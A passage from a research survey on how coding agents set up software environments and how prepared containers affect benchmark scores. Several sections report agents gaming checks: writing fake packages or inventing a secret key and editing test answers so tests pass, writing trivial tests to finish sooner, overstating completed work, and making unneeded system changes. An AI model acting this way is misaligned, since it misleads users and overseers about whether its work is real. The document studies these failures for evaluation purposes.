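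Newer agents don't always make false claims when they have the chance. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 14 combinations of model and scaffold on small repositories where a shortcut would look like a finished job. Most combinations never claimed to have finished the job after taking the shortcut in 12 runs. Those repositories always had a proper solution, but setup can be impossible if a package requires a password that the agent doesn't have.

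### When a dependency cannot be obtained

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a student report from Uppsala University, tests how agents respond when they cannot get a required package. The main experiments use two small repositories that each need a package from a server the agent cannot use. One server is on a company network, and the other requires a certificate the agent lacks. The agent should report that setup is impossible. If the tests pass, the agent must have written a substitute for the package or changed the tests.

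With the model Qwen3.5-Plus, Repo2Run and SetupX each made the tests pass in 15 of 16 runs. Matter then added a rule against substitutes and a way to report the problem, which ended the run:

| Version | Repo2Run, tests passed | SetupX, tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Rule and reporting option added to the prompt | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| The same, with all actions as structured tool calls | 13 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
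| The same, with a prompt that puts less weight on passing tests | 0 of 16 | Not tested |

Agents got a separate repository, which could be set up properly, working in every graded run, so the rule did not make them give up on ordinary setup.

The rule alone did not prevent substitutes. In an earlier experiment with SetupX, the prompt forbade them, but 15 of 24 runs still produced one. One agent repeated the rule, then described its substitute as "providing the missing dependency that the project requires" and wrote it. Without a rule, an option to report problems did not help either. In a simpler scaffold that Matter built, where this option was the only change, neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna used it, and all 32 runs produced a substitute.

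This also happened in one real project, NoneBot2. Matter added a security test that needed a secret key, but did not supply the key. SetupX's agent invented a key, wrote a package that returned it, and changed the test's expected answer to match. In three other real projects, Matter removed a component that was still available from a public source, and SetupX restored it correctly.

These rates apply only when an honest pass is impossible, so they don't show how often agents invent packages in ordinary repositories, where most dependencies are public. They suggest that a company's agent could invent packages when it lacks access to a private registry. If the evaluator checks only whether the tests pass, the company may believe it has a working environment when an important part of the software is fake.

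A check can also pass because it tests the wrong copy of the software. If an agent setting up the repository of a published Python library installs the release from the public package index, a test may import that release instead of the code in the repository. Fu and colleagues forbid this in BootstrapAgent's instructions, but no study covered here measures how often it happens.

Editing a repository's files can be a legitimate part of setup. One DeployBench task uses SILT, a data storage system from 2011 that no longer compiles with current libraries. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line compatibility file and changed eight other source files, and the result passed the hidden check. GPT-5.4 Mini made simpler substitutions, could not finish the build and reported partial success. ResearchEnvBench's rules would have disallowed GPT-5.3-Codex's repair because it changed existing files. An evaluator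 who allows such edits needs a check that the agent cannot change, in order to tell a good repair from a rewritten test.

### Changes that disappear and changes that remain

Some setup steps stop working when the session ends. Arora and colleagues saw this in SetupBench, where a tool was missing from a new terminal. Scaffolds also differ in what they keep between commands. The scaffold Matter built keeps installed packages and changed files, but not environment variables. If a program needs a variable to find its database, the agent has to save it in a file or set it again each time.

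No one seems to have measured how often people lose an agent's changes this way. A final replay, like the one Li and colleagues built into HerAgent, can expose such losses before a person takes over the environment.

In a prepared container, this problem hardly arises, because the designers have already saved the installation in the image.

Other changes persist when they shouldn't. An agent on a developer's computer might upgrade a system library for one project and break another that needs the old version. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured unnecessary changes to the environment, such as installing packages or altering system settings, during ordinary coding tasks like completing a function, moving it to another file or running it. A language model read the logs and judged whether each change had been necessary.

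On the code-writing tasks, this judge found unnecessary changes in 9.83% of runs by Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate for OpenHands ranged from 3.17% to 10.00%, depending on the model. The rate for smolagents, another open-source scaffold, was at most 0.50%. The highest rate anywhere in the study was 53%. All these models date from 2025.

The study does not measure damage to other projects, and no other source here gives a rate for it. An extra package may do no harm, and a language model may misjudge what a task needed. Still, a benchmark that grades only the final code would not count these changes, because the evaluator can discard the container, whereas the changes would remain on a personal computer.

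A failed attempt can also leave behind packages that cause later errors. Zhou and colleagues describe a run on fhempy, a Python extension for home automation. The package manager Poetry stopped because of a lockfile conflict, so Repo2Run tried similar commands and then switched to pip. Pip installed different versions, which caused further errors. As in the DataHub example, undoing only the last command may then not be enough.

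### Package names that do not exist

Language models sometimes suggest packages that nobody has published. If an agent tries to install one, the package index normally returns an error and the agent can try something else. But someone may have since registered the name and put harmful code there, a practice known as slopsquatting. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) traces the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

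*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that leading models of 2026 invented package names at rates of 3.6% to 5.0%. Even the model with the lowest rate produced 605 different invented names over 39,969 prompts. All the models did worse with Python than with JavaScript, the reverse of what Spracklen and colleagues found in 2025. Packages now exist under some of the invented names, and at least one contained malware.

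The rate may be higher for models that people run on their own computers. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), an automatic classifier flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models (21.7%). Only about half of the flagged names did not exist, so about 11% of all the names were invented. The other half were real entries with suspicious descriptions, and some of these came from ordinary confusion. For example, Python code imports `skimage`, but the package to install is called `scikit-image`. An agent that sets up a repository with an incomplete requirements file often has to guess package names from imports like this.

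Both studies count names that models suggested, not packages that were installed. None of the sources here measures how often setup agents install a package under an invented name. That rate could be much lower than the rates in the two studies, because agents can take most names from the repository's own files. An agent that works in a prepared container without network access cannot make this mistake.

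### How often these problems occur in use

Step records can show where a run failed. They can distinguish an agent that never noticed a missing package from one that noticed and wrote a fake version of it, even if both environments are useless. They are less reliable evidence of why the run failed. Matter points out that an agent's written reasoning shows what the agent wrote before an action, but not necessarily what caused the action. Some of the counts also depend on automatic labels, such as DeployBench's keyword rules for sorting responses to errors.

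These records also can't show how common a problem is in ordinary use, because researchers chose or built the tasks. EnConda-Bench contains only faulty instructions, DeployBench and ResearchEnvBench contain only research software, and no agent can honestly set up Matter's main test repositories.

The best evidence from real use covers coding in general. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%) of 435 reports from SWE-chat, the collection of developers' own sessions. A report can give a wrong number or an unproven explanation for work that succeeded, so the 37% is not a task failure rate.

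In a separate set of cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, which resembles the AdaLoRA failure, an agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start without hanging. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions, describes a similar case in which an agent said that all ten parts of a task were complete, and the user then got an error because a database column was missing.

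Neither study gives a separate rate for setup. Researchers could measure one by randomly sampling sessions in which an agent had to install something, rebuilding each environment on a clean machine and comparing the result with the agent's report. The sample would also have to include sessions whose changes the user threw away, which SWE-chat leaves out.

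## Comparing results with and without a prepared environment

The clearest test of whether prepared containers inflate scores would be to give an agent the same bug twice, once in a prepared container and once in a bare environment, and grade both patches the same way. No study covered here does exactly that. Some also change the grading, and others compare different sets of tasks, so their main results mix the effect of setup with other effects.

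### Three jobs, apart and together

Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, tested six models on 489 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench. They left out trivial edits by keeping only changes that took at least a day and drew a review comment. Each task comes in four forms:

- To set up the environment, the agent starts with the source code in a container that has only an operating system and a language runtime.
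- To change the code, it starts in a prepared container with a description of the issue.
- To write tests, it starts in a prepared container where the code is already fixed.
- In the combined form, it gets the raw repository and the issue description, and does all three jobs in one session.

Guan and colleagues argue that benchmarks with prepared environments create an "illusion of capability". The best model fully solved 13.5% of the combined tasks, while the best score for the code change alone was 40.1%.

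| Model | Setup | Code change | Test writing | Product of the three | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 40.1% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 12.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 16.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 66.5% | 28.8% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.4% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 34.5% | 52.1% | 11.0% | 2.2% |

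A combined task counts as solved only if the agent gets full marks on all three jobs. If success at each job were independent of the others, the expected rate would be the product of the three separate rates. For GPT-5.4 that product is 12.0%, close to its actual rate of 10.8%, so the need for three successes explains nearly all of its fall from 39.7%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this requirement explains about two thirds of the fall.

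The product of the separate success rates probably underestimates the expected combined rate, because some repositories are easier than others for all three jobs. Multiplying the rates within each source dataset and then averaging the products gives an expected rate of 24% for Sonnet and 13% for GPT-5.4. By this measure, Sonnet solved half as many combined tasks as expected.

Test writing also lowers the combined score, and SWE-bench doesn't require agents to write tests. If Sonnet had to set up the environment and change the code, but not write tests, its expected rate would be 0.781 × 0.401, or 31%, nine points below its score in a prepared container. The same calculation gives a drop of 11 points for GPT-5.4. These drops are better estimates of how much prepared containers raise scores than the fall from 40% to below 14%.

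In the combined sessions, Sonnet's rate of full marks fell most for test writing, from 67% to 33%. It fell from 40% to 26% for the code change and from 78% to about 70% for setup, while GPT-5.4's rate for setup stayed at about 72%. The new rates are estimates based on the appendix's counts of tasks that gained or lost full marks on each job. Guan and colleagues found that agents often wrote trivial tests that their own code would pass, apparently to finish sooner.

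### How the grading affects the comparison

Each job gets two scores of up to two points, one from reviewing the work and one from running it. A combined task can therefore earn 12 points, and it counts as solved only if it earns all 12. In one task, Sonnet had to add version numbers to the configuration of Flipt, a server written in Go. It set up the repository and made the change correctly, earning full marks for the environment and the code. On the old code, however, its tests stopped with a compilation error instead of a failed check. This cost one point, so the task counted as unsolved.

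Sonnet's execution score for setup rose from 85.0 out of 100 in the separate task to 97.6 in the combined one, but the two scores measure different things. According to the detailed scoring rules, the relevant project tests have to pass in the separate task. In the combined task, the tools have to start, the main packages have to import and the test program only has to find the tests. Pan and colleagues found that agents' scores can be about 21 points lower for running tests than for finding them, so the combined task's easier check could alone account for the rise of about 13 points. Guan and colleagues suggest that the agent discovers faults in the environment during later work and goes back to fix them, which may also happen.

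The execution score for Sonnet's code changes rose even more, from 57.2 in the separate task to 89.7 in the combined task, but the scoring rules again differ. In the separate task, a patch scores zero if it fails any of the tests for the issue. In the combined task, a patch gets full marks if it passes "almost all" tests, and these may be the agent's own tests if the judge considers them good enough. The rise is therefore weak evidence that setting up a repository helps an agent write better code.

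Another rule has the opposite effect. If the environment does not start in a combined task, the execution scores for the code and the tests are automatically zero, even if the agent wrote a correct patch.

The judge is an agent that runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and can see the developers' fix. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 97% of the combined runs. When Guan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 judge the same sample of combined runs, the solve rates were 6.3% and 4.2%, respectively, so GPT-5.4 accepted a third fewer solutions. The ranking of the models was the same with both judges.

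The time limits also differ, at 90 minutes for each separate task and three hours for the combined one. The limits probably had little effect, because the median combined session took Sonnet 12 minutes and GPT-5.4 11 minutes. GPT-5.4 took 20 minutes when setup was its only task, so it seems to have put less work into the environment when it also had other jobs. MiniMax-M2.7 took 14 minutes for setup alone but six for all three jobs, which suggests it often gave up early on the combined task.

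### What happened without the setup job

Guan and colleagues also removed one job at a time from the combined task. The scores for the remaining jobs fell in every case, and removing test writing hurt the setup and code scores especially.

The most relevant result is that code and test scores both fell when agents no longer had to do setup, although they should have risen if setup holds agents back. It is unclear from the paper whether these agents started in a prepared container or just had no instructions to install anything. Lower scores in a prepared container would count against the idea that such containers inflate scores, but they would be expected if the agents had no working environment. The appendix compares separate and combined tasks in detail but gives no figures for this experiment.

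### Web services with and without a prepared runtime

*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides success into a setup stage and a later stage. Its 224 tasks cover back ends, the server side of web applications, in eight programming languages. In each task, the agent has to write code that was removed from a working service. In one Java project, for example, the agent writes the methods that add, list and delete comments on an article.

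In 132 of the tasks, the files for building and starting the service are already there. In the other 92, the agent also has to write a Dockerfile. The evaluator builds and starts the service in a new container from the agent's files, then sends it requests to see whether it behaves correctly.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, solving an average of 63.2% of all tasks over three attempts. Of the 92 tasks without a prepared runtime, about 78% produced a service that started, and about 80% of those services then passed the tests. These figures are enough to estimate a separate success rate for each group:

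- Without a prepared runtime, Sonnet solved 0.78 × 0.80, or about 62%, of the 92 tasks. That is 57.4 tasks.
- Over both groups, it solved 63.2% of 224 tasks, or 141.6.
- With a prepared runtime, it therefore solved 84.2 of the 132 tasks, or about 64%.

The 80% refers only to services that started, so this multiplication, unlike the one for SWE-Cycle, does not assume that the stages are independent. Both percentages are rounded. If each is accurate to within half a point, the gap between the two groups is between zero and three points.

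Despite the small gap, setup was still a problem for Sonnet, since about 22% of the services in the second group never started. The two groups contain different tasks, and the 132 with a prepared runtime may have been harder to code. Sonnet's results give some support for this, because it solved 64% of the prepared tasks but 80% of the tasks whose services it started itself. The services that started may also have been the easier ones in their group.

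GPT-5 got fewer than half of the 92 services to start, but more than 80% of those that started then worked. Yang and colleagues conclude that setup is the main bottleneck and hides how well the model can code. The size of this effect is uncertain. If exactly half of the services had started and 80% of those had worked, GPT-5 would have solved 40% of the tasks that had no prepared runtime. To reach its overall score of 49.4%, it would then have had to solve about 56% of the tasks that had one. That is a substantial gap of 16 points, but 56% is still far below 80%. The high success rate after startup is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5 would do if every environment were ready.

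Some services fail to start because of errors in the agent's code rather than poor setup. The evaluator builds the service with that code, so a Java compilation error also stops the build. Other failures come from environment problems, such as a missing package or a Dockerfile that copies files from the wrong folder.

Yang and colleagues used a GPT-5 agent to build the benchmark's environments and kept a task only if the service worked, so GPT-5 can evidently set up these projects under some conditions. In the evaluation, agents were instructed to write the Dockerfile only after completing the code, and the example Dockerfile was for Python even when the project was in Java. A different prompt might have raised the startup rate.

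### How much better setup could help

*GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes 65% of agents' failures to setup. In each of the 54 tasks, the agent has to install an existing repository's dependencies and then use the repository to produce a practical result, such as a colorized old photograph or a recording with the noise removed. The researchers chose repositories that were simple to set up, and experts first completed every task themselves.

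The best system, OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48.15% of the tasks. Perfect setup would not necessarily have prevented 65% of its failures, because the 65% figure comes from several other combinations of model and scaffold, all from 2024 and 2025. Each failure also has only one label, so an agent that could not install the repository might still have failed by misusing it if the installation had worked.

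The best system produced a usable output file on 72.22% of the tasks, which suggests that its environment worked on those tasks. It failed 52% of all tasks, including the 28% where it produced no usable file, so setup probably caused no more than about 54% of its failures. This limit is rough, because an agent whose installation fails can sometimes produce a poor result by another method.

GPT-4o in OpenHands solved more tasks when Ni and colleagues raised the time limit for each step from 2 to 30 minutes. Some apparent setup failures were therefore installations that had not finished.

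### The same papers with and without a Dockerfile

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison of starting states. Agents run the code of published papers and answer questions about the results, such as a model's accuracy after a certain number of training rounds. The medium and hard levels use the same 45 test papers and the same questions. At the medium level, the agent gets a Dockerfile and instructions for running it, while at the hard level it has to install everything using the README.

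| Agent and model | With a Dockerfile | Without a Dockerfile |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o mini | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT, GPT-4o mini | 2.2% | 2.2% |

For CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, the drop is 36 points. Not all of it comes from setup, because at the hard level the agent also has to work out which command produces the results. CORE-Agent's prompts also differ between levels. Still, Siegel and colleagues saw agents repeatedly try to install the same library until they reached the $4 spending limit. Raising the limit to $10 on a separate set of papers increased GPT-4o's score only from 26% to 31%.

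This gap has nearly closed. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, corrected faulty tasks in the hard level, where agents still get no Dockerfile, and added new ones. CORE-Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 answered all 39 tasks correctly, and OpenAI's Codex CLI scored 97.4% with GPT-5.3-Codex and with some settings of GPT-5.4. A prepared environment could raise those scores by at most 2.6 points. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, GPT-5.2 also scored 100%.

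Nadgir and colleagues examined 390 attempts by ten combinations of models, scaffolds and settings. Of the 56 that failed, they attribute only six to a dependency problem, all in the scaffold OpenCode. Another 17 ran out of time, some because of setup problems. In one, the agent spent its time compiling a package that the analysis did not need. Setup problems also caused some of the wrong answers. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent could not load an R package that needs Java, so it switched to a simpler calculation and reported the wrong value. Setup therefore caused more than six failures, but all 56 failures make up only 14% of the attempts.

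An agent can reach a correct answer without a complete environment. In one run, GPT-5.4 avoided a version conflict between R packages by writing a small substitute for one of them, with just enough in it to load the data. The rest of the paper's code then ran. The run counted as a success because the benchmark grades the answer, but someone who wanted to do more with the code might still need the real package.

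The selection of these papers also favors code that is easier to set up and run. All the original papers came from Code Ocean, a site that stores research code together with a working environment. Siegel and colleagues kept only those with a README, a fairly simple run command and results that they could reproduce themselves. As with SWE-bench, projects that nobody had managed to set up could not become tasks.

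In a small experiment without that filter, five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 other papers, some with the help of GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. The agent completed 19 of its 25 sessions without help. It started in a container that already supported Python and R, and there were no verified results to check its answers against. The experiment suggests that current agents can handle much of the setup for less carefully chosen research code, but it doesn't give a precise success rate.

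### Fixing bugs without running anything

In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents can fix a bug just by reading the code. They used the OpenHands scaffold to run models on the same SWE-bench tasks, once in prepared containers and once in a general sandbox without the project's dependencies. In the sandbox, the agents could read and edit files but were not allowed to run Python or install packages.

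| Model | Verified, prepared | Verified, nothing run | Multilingual, prepared | Multilingual, nothing run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.2% | 69.5% | 74.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 71.3% | 56.9% | 64.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 69.6% | 59.4% | 54.7% | 44.3% |
| SWE-HERO-32B | 62.2% | 57.7% | 44.1% | 42.2% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the prepared container raised scores by 4.5 to 14.4 points. SWE-HERO-32B gained the least, probably because Ludwig and colleagues trained it mainly on sessions where the agent could not run code.

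This is a test of having no environment, and an agent that is free to install packages could do better. It could also do worse, if it spends most of its time on a failed installation. But the results show that the earlier calculation for 1,000 repositories was too pessimistic, because it assumed that an agent never fixes a bug without a working environment. Let *g* be the share of bugs that the agent fixes in the repositories it cannot set up. The total then becomes

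279 + 690 × [*r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *g*].

Without running anything, MiniMax-M2.5 solved 77% as many Multilingual tasks as it did in the prepared containers. If the same ratio held for the 690 rejected repositories, and *f* were 60%, then *g* would be about 46%. An agent that could not set up any of those repositories would then solve about 598 of the 1,000 bugs, or 60%, rather than the 28% in the earlier table.

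That is probably too optimistic, because a model is likely to remember less about an obscure repository than about SWE-bench's well-known projects. Ludwig and colleagues also point out that some bugs, such as timing errors between parallel processes, are hard to find without running the program. But an agent can still fix a bug after failing to set up the environment, so a benchmark that gives no credit for the patch when the environment is broken will overstate how much setup problems hurt bug fixing.

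An evaluator can measure bug fixing separately from environment setup by taking the patch an agent wrote without a prepared environment and testing it in the designers' container. Replaying the agent's setup separately would show whether its own environment worked. Comparing the patch results with those from agents that started in the prepared container would isolate the effect of the starting environment on bug fixing.

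### Whether model rankings change

In SWE-Cycle, the models ranked differently on code changes in prepared containers than on the combined task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on code changes, followed by GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1. On the combined task, GLM-5.1 came first with 66 tasks solved, compared with 60 for Sonnet and 53 for GPT-5.4, though differences of this size could be chance.

Lower in the ranking, Kimi-K2.5 fell from fourth to last and Qwen-3.5 rose from last to fourth. That change is too large to dismiss, but it may have little to do with which models can build a working environment. Kimi's environments usually ran, and its execution score for setup was 89.8 out of 100, but its review score was only 65.9. On the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it solved 0.4% in the combined form, while every other model solved at least 8%. A repeated flaw in its setup scripts could explain this pattern. In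 one run by Qwen-3.5, for example, the judge objected that the agent had created the Python environment with a different tool from the one requested.

In ABC-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a large lead over GPT-5 on the 92 tasks without a prepared runtime. Its lead on the 132 tasks with one depends on GPT-5's exact startup rate. If 80% of the started services worked, Sonnet would lead by about eight points at a startup rate of 50%, and the two would be level at 36%. The prepared runtime narrows the gap and might remove it.

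The other two comparisons show similar changes in rank between systems with close scores. In 2024, AutoGPT with GPT-4o did better than CORE-Agent with GPT-4o mini when both had a Dockerfile, and worse when they did not. The test used only 45 papers, so the reversal could be chance. Among the models Ludwig and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Coder-Next ranked second on SWE-bench Verified with a prepared container and last without one, but only 2.5 points separated the bottom three models when there was no container. MiniMax-M2.5 ranked first in both cases, and the order of the models did not change on the Multilingual tasks.

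The scaffold can matter as much as the starting state. In ABC-Bench, GPT-5 solved about half of the tasks in OpenHands but fewer than 20% in mini-SWE-agent. In the updated CORE-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, mostly because using CORE-Agent caused it to report the wrong result or misread a chart. So even when two models start from the same bare container, their ranking can depend on which scaffold each one uses.
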